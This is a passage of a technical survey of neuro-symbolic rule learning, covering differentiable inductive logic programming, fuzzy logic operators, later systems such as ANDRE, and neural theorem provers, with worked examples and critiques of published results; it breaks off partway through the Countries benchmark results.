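# Differentiable Logic and Neuro-Symbolic Rule Learning Since 2017

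## Background: logical rules, neural networks and why people tried to join them

Neuro-symbolic rule learning is a branch of machine learning in which systems are trained like neural networks but produce a set of logical rules, or something a person can convert into one. Work since 2017 includes programs that learn rules from examples, theorem provers that match symbols by the similarity of their vectors, classifiers that come with a logical formula for each class, and networks built from logic gates. More recently, some researchers have tried to extract rules from the networks behind language models.

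A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A loss measures how wrong the outputs are, calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the loss, and each weight is moved a small step that way. This is repeated thousands of times. What the network learns is stored in its weights, which people can't read directly. A logical rule, by contrast, is an if-then statement that a person can read, dispute and check, such as "if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y, then X is a grandparent of Y".

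People tried to join logical rules and neural networks because each has strengths the other lacks. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, write that rule learners produce programs people can inspect and verify, and that they generalise well from a handful of examples. Neural networks tolerate wrong labels and accept raw pixels, but they often fail outside the range of their training data. For example, a network that has learned to add 10-digit numbers may manage 20 digits and then deteriorate at 100. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, add that nothing in a symbolic rule about chairs connects the word "chair" to a picture of one. Evans and Grefenstette also concede that a long machine-made program is hard to follow, though still easier than a table of floating-point numbers.

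Efforts to combine logical rules with neural networks are older than deep learning. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) describes KBANN, a system from the early 1990s that arranged a set of rules as a tree and chose a network's weights so that the network gave the same answers as the rules. KBANN then added spare units with zero weights, which training could turn into new rules.

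### Facts, rules and derivations

A small program from Evans and Grefenstette introduces the vocabulary. It describes a graph with three nodes, a, b and c, whose arrows form a loop.

```
edge(a,b).    edge(b,c).    edge(c,a).

connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
```

Here *edge* and *connected* are predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of things. A predicate applied to terms is an atom. Terms are either constants, in lower case, or variables, in upper case. An atom without variables, such as edge(a,b), is a ground atom. The first line of the program lists three ground atoms as background facts. The other two lines are rules, or clauses. The atom to the left of the arrow is the head, and the atoms to the right are the body. The comma means "and", so the head is true if every atom in the body is true. Together, the rules say that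 one node is connected to another if an edge leads from the first to the second, or from the first to some node Z that is connected to the second.

Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies the rules until nothing new appears:

1. The starting set holds the three edges.
2. The first rule adds connected(a,b), connected(b,c) and connected(c,a).
3. The second rule adds connected(a,c), because edge(a,b) and connected(b,c) are now both in the set. It adds connected(b,a) and connected(c,b) in the same way.
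4. The second rule adds connected(a,a), connected(b,b) and connected(c,c), since each node can reach itself around the loop.
5. Another pass adds nothing, and the procedure stops.

The program entails exactly the twelve atoms in the final set. Forward chaining must eventually stop in this example because two predicates and three constants allow only eighteen ground atoms.

Backward chaining starts from a query, such as connected(a,c). The first rule would need edge(a,c), which is not a fact. The second needs some Z with edge(a,Z) and connected(Z,c). The fact edge(a,b) supplies Z = b, which leaves connected(b,c) to prove, and the first rule reduces that to edge(b,c), which is a fact. The proof uses only these two facts from the graph. However, if the graph also had an isolated node d, a naive backward search for connected(a,d) would go from a to b to c and back to a forever. Softened versions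 of both procedures appear later, forward chaining in differentiable inductive logic programming and backward chaining in neural theorem provers.

The rules above are first-order, meaning they contain variables and so hold for any node. Propositional rules have no variables. Marra and colleagues illustrate the difference with Socrates. In propositional logic, mortal_socrates ← human_socrates is one rule and Aristotle needs another, with nothing in the symbols' structure to connect the two. In first-order logic, mortal(X) ← human(X) covers everyone. Over a finite set of constants, one can always turn first-order rules into propositional ones by writing out every substitution, which is called grounding, but the number of rules grows quickly. The second *connected* rule has three variables, so it becomes 27 ground rules on three nodes and a million on a hundred. A logic gate network, in which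 each unit computes one Boolean function of normally two inputs, is propositional, so what it learns covers only a fixed list of inputs.

### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming, or ILP, runs the process in the other direction: given facts and examples, find the rules. An ILP problem has three parts. B is a set of background facts, P a set of positive examples and N a set of negative examples. A solution is a set of rules R such that

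- B and R together entail every atom in P, and
- B and R together entail no atom in N.

In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) call a set of rules "complete" if it meets the first condition and "consistent" if it meets the second.

Suppose B says which number is zero and which number follows which, P contains even(0), even(2), even(4) and so on, and N contains even(1), even(3), even(5). One solution that Evans and Grefenstette give is

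```
even(X)    ← zero(X)
even(X)    ← even(Y), succ2(Y,X)
succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The learner has to invent the relation *succ2* ("two more than") itself, a step known as predicate invention. The solution is also recursive, since *even* appears in its own definition, and this lets it cover numbers of any size. Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020), in *Turning 30*, make the same point with a program that returns the last letter of a word. The program takes two rules with recursion, but needs a separate rule for each word length without it.

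Traditional ILP systems find R by search. They build candidate rules from the available predicates and test combinations against the examples. With n candidate rules there are 2ⁿ possible programs, so the designer has to restrict the candidates, and too tight a restriction can exclude the correct program.

One mislabelled example can also make a strict search fail. In a toy problem from Cropper and Dumančić, Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, Alice and Claire enjoy lego, and only Alice is happy. The candidates are six rules for happiness, each with one or two of these conditions in the body. Only one is complete and consistent: a person is happy if they build lego and enjoy it. Suppose Dave is mislabelled as happy. The only candidate that covers him is "estate agents are happy", which also covers Claire, so no combination of the six is a solution and the search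 returns nothing. If Bob is mislabelled instead, the search returns the wrong rule, that all lego builders are happy. A learner with a richer rule language can also overfit by adding a clause for each mislabelled example. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) identifies this as the usual kind of overfitting in ILP.

Evans and Grefenstette took this brittleness as a main reason to bring in neural networks, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, likewise describe ILP's solutions as very sensitive to noise. This criticism is fair to ILP as strictly defined, but most working ILP systems relax the definition. Aleph, a long-established system, by default scores a rule by the number of positives it covers minus the number of negatives it covers. With Dave mislabelled, the intended rule scores 1 and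 every other candidate scores 0 or less, so Aleph picks the right rule. With Bob mislabelled, it still picks the wrong one, though four examples are probably too few for any method to do better. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, say that most ILP approaches learn from noisy data. They describe one system, MaxSynth, that minimises the length of the program plus the number of training errors.

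So noise alone is a weak argument for gradients, and perception is a better one. A search over rules needs inputs that are already atoms, each of them true or false, and a photograph doesn't come in that form. A neural network can turn the photograph into atoms. If the resulting answer is wrong, a gradient can be used to work out which of the network's weights to change, but the search provides no way to do this.

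### From true and false to numbers

Gradient descent cannot work directly on an ordinary logic program, because each candidate rule is either in the program or not. Adding or removing a rule may change several answers at once or none at all, and a rule cannot be partly included, so the loss has no useful gradient to follow.

Relaxation replaces true/false operations with smooth functions on numbers between 0 and 1. Evans and Grefenstette give each atom a value in that range instead of true or false, and give each candidate definition of a predicate a weight instead of turning it on or off. A small change in a weight then makes a small change in the answers.

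The logical connectives need numerical versions too. NOT x is normally 1 − x. For AND there are three common choices.

| Version of AND | Formula | x = 0.8, y = 0.7 | x = 0.6, y = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | min(x, y) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Product | x · y | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

All three agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. They differ for values in between, and the difference grows with longer rules. For ten atoms, each with value 0.9, the minimum gives 0.9, the product about 0.35 and the Łukasiewicz version 0. The choice also affects training. The product version did best in Evans and Grefenstette's tests because it passes gradients to both inputs, while the others often pass them to one or neither. In long rules, however, its gradients shrink as the factors multiply, according to *sLTN* (2026), a paper on a current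 neuro-symbolic framework. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that the Łukasiewicz version keeps a usable gradient only while the values of n atoms add up to more than n − 1, and ten atoms at 0.9 add up to exactly that.

None of these functions preserves all of ordinary logic. If x is 0.5, "x and not x", which should be false, is 0.5 under the minimum and 0.25 under the product. The Łukasiewicz version correctly gives 0, but it also gives 0 for "x and x", which should equal x. Van Krieken and colleagues compared many such operators and got their largest improvements from non-standard combinations that break the usual logical laws.

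A trained soft model must therefore be converted into a logic program by choosing definite rules or gates, a step called discretisation. The accuracy lost in this step is called the discretisation gap. Any proof about the final rules holds for the soft model only to the extent that the two agree.

### Who supplies the rules

Many systems that combine logic with neural networks, such as the well-known DeepProbLog, do not learn rules. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) trained the system on pairs of images of handwritten digits. The programmer writes the rule that the two digits are read and added, and the system learns only the network that reads a digit, with the sums as its only labels. Logic Tensor Networks also start from rules that people write. In the version that Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) present in *Logic Tensor Networks*, a neural network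 computes the truth value of each predicate, and training pushes these networks towards satisfying a list of formulas, for instance that friendship is symmetric.

DeepProbLog still uses its addition rule when it answers a query, whereas in a Logic Tensor Network the formulas mainly shape the loss. Marra and colleagues point out that knowledge added through the loss ends up hidden in the weights, which makes the network harder to control and interpret. A reader can learn from the formulas what the designers wanted, but not whether the network satisfies them on a new input.

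Most systems that learn rules avoid an open-ended search. *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2020) observes that they list candidate clauses from a template and then learn weights over the list. The designer therefore still decides which rules are possible. The distinction between learning rules and using supplied ones is not sharp. DeepProbLog, for example, can fill in blanks that a programmer has left in a program, which is a modest kind of rule learning.

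### Rules that are the model and rules about a model

After discretisation, a learned logic program is itself the model. Running it means applying its rules, so anything proved about the rules also holds for the model's behaviour. The alternative is to leave a trained network unchanged and fit rules to it afterwards. In the 1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik did this with TREPAN, an algorithm that fed inputs to a trained network and grew a decision tree to reproduce its answers.

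The usual measure for rules of this second kind is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since rules that copy a network's mistakes score well on it. It is also an average over the inputs chosen for testing. Rules with 95 per cent fidelity on a thousand inputs disagree with the network on fifty, and those fifty may be the ones a safety reviewer cares about. Even perfect agreement on the tested inputs does not show how the network arrives at its answers.

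The neural network in a language model is nearly always a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a vector of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Its characteristic operation is attention, which computes how much weight each position should give to the other positions available to it, usually the earlier ones, and mixes in information from them according to those weights.

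A transformer has no labelled predicates, so anyone who wants rules must first find something for the rules to refer to. The usual candidates are features, which are directions or single units in the network's internal activity that respond to a recognisable property of the input, such as text in French. Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which express the activity at some point in the network as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. A person or another language model then has to label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, and a rule that relies on a wrong label will be easy to read but misleading.

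## Learning rules by gradient descent: differentiable inductive logic programming

Evans and Grefenstette built differentiable inductive logic programming, or differentiable ILP, at DeepMind to learn logic programs by gradient descent. The system lists every rule a template allows and applies them all at once by forward chaining, each in proportion to its weight. Training shifts the weight towards rules that give the right answers, leaving a few that a person can read.

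### From a template to candidate rules

A rule template has two settings. One is the number of variables that may appear in the body but not in the head. The other is whether the body uses predicates the system is still learning, which makes recursion possible. The user also chooses how many helper predicates the system may invent, how many arguments each takes, and how many steps of forward chaining to run.

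Other restrictions keep the list of candidate rules short. Every rule body has exactly two atoms, every learned predicate has at most two rules, no rule contains a constant, and no predicate takes more than two arguments. In principle, the limits on body length and number of rules don't reduce the range of programs the system can express, because helper predicates can break a longer program into rules of this size. The system also discards any rule that has a head variable missing from its body, repeats its head in its body, or differs from another rule only in the order of its body atoms.

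Suppose the background facts are p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,d), and the target q should hold between two constants whenever a chain of p facts leads from one to the other. A template with no extra variables and no recursion yields 8 candidate rules for q. A template with one extra variable and recursion yields 58. The intended program takes one rule from each list:

```
q(X,Y) ← p(X,Y), p(X,Y)
q(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)
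```

The repeated atom is harmless and only fills the second place in the body. There are 8 × 58 = 464 ways to define q. Some earlier ILP systems gave each candidate rule an on/off switch and passed the problem to a logical solver. Differentiable ILP instead stores one number W[j,k] for each pair of rules, in a matrix with 8 rows and 58 columns, and applies a softmax:

W*[j,k] = exp(W[j,k]) / (sum of exp(W[j′,k′]) over all pairs)

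The softmax turns the numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so W* is a probability distribution over the 464 definitions.

Evans and Grefenstette first tried giving each rule its own weight, which needed only 8 + 58 = 66 weights. They reluctantly abandoned this design because it got stuck on harder tasks. It had to merge conclusions from two rules about the same predicate by keeping the larger value, which lost information. They weighted pairs of rules instead, and the memory this required became the system's main limitation.

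### One step of forward chaining as arithmetic

Differentiable ILP holds a list of truth values, one for each ground atom, and each candidate rule becomes a function from one such list to another. Take the rule

```
r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)
```

with two constants, a and b, and these values:

| Atom | Value | Atom | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(a,a) | 1.0 | q(a,a) | 0.1 |
| p(a,b) | 0.9 | q(a,b) | 0 |
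| p(b,a) | 0 | q(b,a) | 0.2 |
| p(b,b) | 0 | q(b,b) | 0.8 |

The atom r(a,a) can hold in two ways, with Z = a or with Z = b. The function multiplies the two body atoms in each case and keeps the larger product:

- r(a,a) = max(1.0 × 0.1, 0.9 × 0.2) = max(0.1, 0.18) = 0.18
- r(a,b) = max(1.0 × 0, 0.9 × 0.8) = max(0, 0.72) = 0.72
- r(b,a) and r(b,b) are both 0, because p(b,a) and p(b,b) are 0.

Before training begins, the system uses ordinary discrete logic to work out which pairs of atoms support which conclusion. This step needs no gradient. Training then involves only multiplication and comparison, and gradients can pass through both.

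To complete a step, the system takes the larger of the two values that each pair of rules gives an atom. It then averages these results over all pairs, weighted by the shares in W*. Finally, it merges the average y with the atom's value x from the previous step by the formula x + y − xy. Taking the larger of x and y would also keep the result between 0 and 1, but only the larger number would receive a gradient. On the task of learning even numbers through a "two more than" helper, taking the larger value succeeded in 20.5 per cent of runs, and the formula in 48.5 per cent.

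With this formula, deriving an atom a second time raises its value, whereas in ordinary logic it changes nothing. Suppose pairs containing the rule above hold 75 per cent of the weight and the other pairs contribute nothing to r(a,b). After one step, r(a,b) = 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54. A second step adds the same support again, which raises the value to 0.54 + 0.54 − 0.54² ≈ 0.79. An intermediate value therefore depends partly on how many steps the user chose. The effect disappears once all values are 0 or 1.

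After the last step, the system compares the value of the example atom, such as q(a,d), with its label using cross-entropy loss. The loss is small when the value is close to the label and grows steeply as the value approaches the opposite label. Training changes only the weights in W.

### Reading the program

Training lasts 6,000 steps. The user can supply several sets of facts and examples, such as different graphs, and each step uses one of them. This makes the system less likely to learn rules that fit only one set. After training, a person keeps every rule whose share of the weight exceeds 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette call arbitrary.

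For even numbers, the raw result is the program given earlier, with less helpful names:

```
target(X) ← zero(X), zero(X)
target(X) ← target(Y), pred(Y,X)
pred(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The system invented *pred* without giving it a descriptive name, so a reader has to work out from the last line that it means "two less than". The program accepts exactly the even numbers, although training used only 0 to 10. This follows by induction, because 0 is a target, adding 2 to a target gives another target, and no rule produces any other number. The proof assumes that the extracted rules run until they produce nothing new. The soft model runs for a fixed number of steps, and each further even number takes one more step.

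A reader can also find mistakes in the learned rules. In a family-tree task, the system learned that X is a son of Y if Y is X's father and X satisfies an invented predicate, which is true of anyone who is a brother or a father. The invented predicate evidently stands for "male", but it excludes a son with no siblings and no children, so the program misses him. The training examples included no such person, and testing accuracy on similar families would not have revealed the mistake.

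On clean data, successful training put nearly all the weight on a single definition, so the discretisation gap between the soft model and the extracted program was close to zero. Mislabelled examples spread the weight over more rules. The published error figures all come from the soft model, so they do not measure the accuracy lost to discretisation on noisy data.

### Twenty small tasks

Evans and Grefenstette tested differentiable ILP on 20 tasks about arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. They compared it with Metagol, a symbolic ILP system that searches for predicates to fill in rule patterns supplied by the user. Each system had 24 hours on a standard workstation. Differentiable ILP found a correct program for all 20 tasks, and Metagol for 17.

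The three problems that Metagol failed to solve were relatedness in a family tree, connectedness in a graph, and whether a node lies on a loop. Correspondence with Andrew Cropper, one of Metagol's developers, showed that in each case a recursive pattern had followed a cycle in the data forever. Forward chaining does not get trapped this way, so it probably explains differentiable ILP's success on these problems better than gradient descent does. However, Metagol could solve problems that were too large for differentiable ILP, including one about chess strategy that needs three-argument predicates.

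A success in this comparison means that at least one run worked. To measure reliability, the experimenters trained the system from 200 random starting points per task. Every run succeeded on 11 tasks, and between 92 and 97 per cent did on four more. The rates on the other five were 70 per cent for "uncle", 50.5 per cent for "adjacent to a red node", 48.5 per cent for even numbers with the "two more than" helper, 14 per cent for Buzz (multiples of 5) and 10 per cent for Fizz (multiples of 3). The paper's text gives 30 per cent for Buzz, but its table gives 14. Multiplying truth values generally worked better than taking the minimum, but on Buzz taking the minimum did better, succeeding in 35 per cent of runs.

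Fizz needs two helper predicates, "two more than" and "three more than", and the system learned it from the numbers 0 to 6. For Buzz, the experimenters supplied both helpers as background facts, so the system only had to find that 5 is 3 plus 2. They contrast this with a blog post by Joel Grus, whose ordinary neural network was trained on the numbers 100 to 1024 and failed on numbers below 100. The learned rules for Fizz work for any number, but this is clear only from the rules themselves, because the test data covered just 7, 8 and 9.

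Repeated runs can offset a low success rate. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the system about 100 times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 100 fail is about 1 in 38,000. The system can only learn general rules and cannot memorise examples, so they consider it safe to select on training data. However, a general rule can fit every training example and still be wrong, as the definition of "son" was.

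### Wrong labels and the reply from symbolic ILP

To test the effect of noise, the researchers switched the labels of a fixed share of the examples between positive and negative, and kept those wrong labels throughout training. The table gives the mean squared error on test data. A model that predicted 0.5 for every example would score 0.25.

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
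| Predecessor | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 |
| Less than | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Son | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 |
| Connectedness | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| Undirected edge | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 |

The error rises gradually, as one would hope. It rises steeply for "predecessor" because only 9 of the 100 pairs of numbers from 0 to 9 are positive examples, so flipping a fifth of the labels leaves about 7 correct positives and 18 false ones. However, the system solved all six tasks from every random start on clean data, so the results don't show how it would handle noise on a task as hard as Fizz.

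Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, set out to refute the claim that symbolic ILP cannot handle mislabelled data. Their system, ILASP3, is guaranteed to find a program in its search space that minimises the sum of the program's length and a penalty for each example it gets wrong. They obtained the original data for five of the six tasks, all except "son", and set a higher penalty for the rarer class of examples to correct the imbalance. With up to 40 per cent of labels wrong, ILASP3 did about as well as differentiable ILP on most of the five.

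When more than 50 per cent of labels were wrong, differentiable ILP often had a lower error than ILASP3. Its error on "member" was only 0.18 even with 90 per cent of labels wrong. Law and colleagues argue that this is no achievement, because a good learner should learn the opposite concept when most labels are wrong. ILASP3 did this when it learned "greater than or equal to" in place of "less than". Differentiable ILP could not do the same for "member" because it has no way to express "not a member".

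The comparison is enough to refute the general claim, although it is inexact because the two systems search different sets of programs. In a separate test, ILASP3 learned to tell whether a graph contains a closed route through every node, using up to 200 small graphs as examples. It reached well over 90 per cent accuracy with a fifth of the labels wrong. ILASP3 has its own scaling problem, because it writes out every allowed rule before it starts.

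### Learning from images of digits

A purely symbolic learner cannot work from images unaided. For their image experiments, Evans and Grefenstette took a neural network that already recognised handwritten digits, froze its weights, and fed its output to differentiable ILP as truth values. For a picture of a 2, the network might give 0.8 to "the image shows 2" and 0.1 each to 4 and 5. The rule learner received these values together with ordinary facts about which number follows which.

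In the main test, each example was a pair of digit images, labelled by whether the left digit was smaller than the right. The experimenters held out some pairs of numbers from training. If they held out (2,4), the system never saw an image of a 2 next to an image of a 4 during training. They counted a run as successful if it got at least 96 per cent of test pairs right, because a recogniser that is 98 per cent accurate reads both digits correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

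Differentiable ILP did not succeed from every random start, but its success rate held up with 70 per cent of the number pairs missing. An ordinary network that received the same digit outputs got steadily worse as more pairs were removed. The comparison is somewhat uneven because differentiable ILP was given the order of the digits as background facts, whereas the ordinary network had to learn it from the labelled pairs. The experiment does show that a rule learner can use such facts even when its digit inputs are uncertain.

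One of the learned programs defines "less than" much as a textbook would. Another builds a chain of successive numbers upwards from the left digit and checks whether the right digit is in it. This second program is correct, but most readers would have to work through it step by step to see why. The designers fixed by hand which output of the recogniser stood for which number. When they let the system learn this mapping, it sometimes matched outputs to the wrong numbers and still gave correct answers, a problem discussed in a later section.

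### Memory and templates

Memory is the reason the tasks are so small. If there are n ground atoms, c constants, t steps and R pairs of candidate rules, the system stores about

- 2 · n · t · R numbers for the conclusions at each step, and
- 3 · n · c · R numbers for the products of body atoms, when the rules have one extra variable.

With predicates of two arguments, n grows with the square of c, so the second quantity grows with the cube of c. For the small problem about q, with 4 constants, 33 ground atoms, 3 steps and 464 pairs of rules, the two quantities total about 276,000 numbers. The same problem with 100 constants needs about 2.8 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each, and with 1,000 constants it needs about 11 terabytes. Predicates with three arguments would make n grow with the cube of c, so the system excludes them. Evans and Grefenstette did not attempt the larger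 standard ILP datasets, such as Mutagenesis, for the same reason.

Templates raise a different objection, which is that the designer may have built in the answer. The template for even numbers already outlines the solution, since it calls for one plain rule, one recursive rule with an extra variable, and a two-argument helper with a single non-recursive rule. The choice of template also affects how often learning succeeds. All 200 runs learned the even numbers with a one-argument helper, which the system used to define "odd", but fewer than half did with the two-argument helper.

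Evans and Grefenstette reply that other ILP systems must be given more information. Metagol's patterns for the same task fix the position of every variable and the exact form of the recursion, while many older systems require a list of which predicates may appear in a body. A template for differentiable ILP specifies none of this, so the system needs less help than Metagol, though still a substantial amount. Evans and Grefenstette still call the need for templates the key weakness of existing ILP systems, including their own. They also tried searching through all possible templates, starting with the simplest, but this took a large cluster of machines.

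### Successors

Later systems mostly tried to avoid weighting every pair of complete rules. In dNL-ILP (2019), Ali Payani and Faramarz Fekri gave each candidate atom a membership weight m between 0 and 1. The value of a rule's body is the product of 1 − m(1 − x) over all candidate atoms, where x is the atom's truth value. An atom with m = 0 contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged, and an atom with m = 1 contributes x. The number of weights therefore grows with the number of atoms rather than the number of possible rules. alphaILP (2023), a system for images of scenes by Hikaru Shindo and colleagues, kept explicit candidate rules but generated them by beam search, which extends the most promising partial rules and drops the rest.

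*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, May 2026) lets each candidate atom appear in a rule, appear negated, or be absent. A softmax over three weights for each atom sets the share of each option. With eight candidate atoms, a rule has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible bodies but only 24 weights.

ANDRE also replaces multiplication for AND with a weighted average of the atoms' values, in which the smallest value gets by far the most weight. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.7, this gives 0.71, whereas multiplication gives 0.56. The values of long rules therefore do not shrink towards zero. OR works the same way, but with the most weight on the largest value. Extra terms in the loss push each atom towards a single option and discourage malformed rules, such as those with a head variable missing from the body.

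ANDRE does no repeated chaining during training. It first turns the facts into a table with a column for each candidate atom and a row for each way of filling in the variables. This lets it handle much larger problems. The number tasks of 2017 used at most 11 constants, while Sharifi and colleagues use a university dataset with 1,209, which becomes a table of 3.9 million training rows. Training took one to six minutes on the three main knowledge bases.

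On ten classic tasks, most of them from the 2017 paper, ANDRE found programs with 100 per cent accuracy, as did DFORL, an earlier differentiable learner. The comparison table gives differentiable ILP a score of zero on the even-numbers task, which contradicts the original results. Sharifi and colleagues describe ANDRE as free of templates, but the user has to list the candidate atoms with their variables already in place. For "predecessor", the only candidate is successor(X₂,X₁), which is already the full solution. With the 2017 templates, the system had to find the order of the arguments itself. ANDRE doesn't invent helper predicates in any of the ten tasks.

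The noise tests used artificial data. Each example had random values between 0 and 1 for a set of conditions, and a hidden formula of one to three rules determined its label. The experimenters then flipped a share of the labels. ANDRE recovered the formula in 9 of 14 settings and DFORL in 1. ANDRE coped with 25 per cent wrong labels for formulas of one or two rules, and with 15 per cent for three. But the formulas contain no variables, so the tests involve no relations between objects. The labelling also favours ANDRE, because a rule counts as true when the minimum of its conditions' values exceeds 0.5, and ANDRE computes almost exactly that minimum. Two conditions at 0.7 satisfy the rule, but multiplying them gives 0.49, which falls below the threshold.

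ANDRE extracts readable rules from real knowledge bases, but some are plainly wrong. For the relation "located in" among countries and regions, Sharifi and colleagues list seven rules, each with an accuracy of about 99.3 per cent on held-out data. Under one of these rules, X is located in Y whenever both border some third country, so France would be in Germany because both border Switzerland. The nearly identical scores suggest that almost all pairs in the data are negative examples, in which case a rule that seldom applies would score well even if it were wrong.

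## Proving queries with vectors: neural theorem provers

Differentiable ILP treats two predicates as unrelated unless they have the same name, so a learned rule about grandfatherOf can't use a fact stored under grandpaOf, although the two mean the same thing. Such mismatches matter in a knowledge base, a large and usually incomplete collection of facts such as locatedIn(france, europe). Predicting the missing facts is called knowledge-base completion, or link prediction.

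The usual approach gives each predicate and constant a vector of numbers, and scores a possible fact from the vectors of its predicate and its two constants. Training moves symbols with similar uses close together. ComplEx, a strong model of this kind from 2016, uses vectors of complex numbers. These models handle synonyms well, but they score each fact separately, with no explicit way to combine "Abe is the father of Homer" and "Homer is a parent of Bart" into a conclusion about Abe and Bart. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) introduced the neural theorem prover to handle synonyms and combine facts. It follows the backward chaining of the programming language Prolog, but compares symbols by the similarity of their vectors.

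### Backward chaining with soft matching

Prolog does backward chaining with two functions, OR and AND, that call each other. OR looks for any fact or rule head that matches a goal. If a rule head matches, AND passes the atoms in the rule's body to OR one at a time, filling in variables as it finds values for them.

In Prolog, two symbols match only if they are identical. A neural theorem prover gives any two symbols a similarity between 0 and 1:

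similarity(a, b) = exp(−‖v_a − v_b‖ / 2μ²)

Here v_a and v_b are the two vectors, ‖v_a − v_b‖ is the distance between them, and μ is a constant. Rocktäschel and Riedel set μ to 1/√2, which reduces the formula to exp(−distance). Identical vectors score 1, and vectors at distance 1 score about 0.37. Variables work as they do in Prolog, so giving a variable a value doesn't lower the proof's score. The score of a proof is the smallest similarity in it, and the score of a goal is the largest score among its proofs.

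Suppose the knowledge base contains two facts and a rule:

```
fatherOf(abe, homer).    parentOf(homer, bart).

grandfatherOf(X,Y) ← fatherOf(X,Z), parentOf(Z,Y)
```

The goal is grandpaOf(abe, bart), and the vectors for grandpaOf and grandfatherOf are 0.1 apart.

1. OR compares the goal with the head of the rule. X becomes abe, Y becomes bart, and the score is exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.
2. AND passes fatherOf(abe, Z) to OR. The first fact matches exactly, so Z becomes homer and the score stays at 0.90.
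3. AND passes parentOf(homer, bart) to OR. The second fact matches exactly, and the proof ends with a score of 0.90.

OR also tries to match the goal directly with each fact. For the goal to match parentOf(homer, bart), grandpaOf must resemble parentOf and abe must resemble homer. If the larger of the distances between these two pairs of vectors is 1.2, this proof scores exp(−1.2) ≈ 0.30. The goal's score is the higher proof score, 0.90.

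A proof's score is the minimum of its match scores, so a proof with one poor match scores the same as a proof with five equally poor ones. Each training example also updates very few vectors, because the gradient passes only through the weakest match in the best proof. In this case, that match is between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf, so only their vectors change.

Since every symbol matches every other to some degree, a soft proof almost never fails for lack of a match. The system therefore limits the depth of proofs, to two in the experiments, and uses each rule at most once per proof. These limits prevent the endless loops of a naive backward search, but they also lose most of the benefit of recursion. For example, the recursive rule for *connected* in the background section could apply only once in a proof, so it would not cover paths of every length.

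### Rule skeletons and their decoding

A knowledge base lists only true facts, so Rocktäschel and Riedel made false examples by randomly replacing one or both constants in a known fact and keeping only results that were not in the knowledge base. Training pushes the scores of known facts towards 1 and those of the altered facts towards 0. The system hides each known fact while training on it, because the fact would otherwise prove itself with a perfect score.

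To learn rules, the user supplies skeletons such as

```
r(X,Y) ← s(X,Z), t(Z,Y)
```

where r, s and t are unknown predicates, each with its own trainable vector. The skeleton takes part in proofs like any other rule, and gradient descent moves the three vectors along with all the others. After training, the system decodes the rule by replacing each unknown predicate with the named predicate whose vector is nearest. It also reports a confidence, which is the smallest of the similarities between the unknown predicates and the names that replaced them.

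The decoded rule leaves out part of what the model does. Suppose the vector for s is 0.10 from locatedIn and 0.12 from partOf. The decoded rule contains only locatedIn, but the model uses facts about both predicates almost equally, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.89.

Constants can match loosely too. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a faster version of the prover. The model proved that Congo is part of Africa, with a score of 0.787, from a fact listing Congo as an instance of "African country". The decoded rule needed a fact about Africa itself, but "African country" was a close enough match. The decoded rule would not lead to this conclusion under ordinary logic.

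The confidence is easy to misread. It is an upper bound on the score of any proof that uses the rule. A proof reaches the bound when the goal and the facts match the decoded rule exactly, and scores less if any match is weaker. The confidence therefore measures how close the learned vectors are to named predicates, which is different from how often the rule is right. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, list rules learned from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. One of them has a confidence of 0.998:

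```
has_part(X,Y) ← similar_to(Y,X)
```

Under this rule, a thing that is similar to another is also part of it. The high confidence means that the decoding is accurate and that the model can draw this false conclusion.

### Results against ComplEx

Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the prover on four small knowledge bases. Countries covers 244 countries, with their neighbours, subregions and regions, and the task is to predict the region of 20 test countries. It has three versions. S1 removes the regions of the test countries but keeps their subregions. S2 removes the subregions as well, so the system has to use neighbouring countries. S3 also removes the regions of training countries that border a test or development country, which leaves neighbours of neighbours. The system learned a suitable rule for each version:

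```
0.90  locatedIn(X,Y) ← locatedIn(X,Z), locatedIn(Z,Y)
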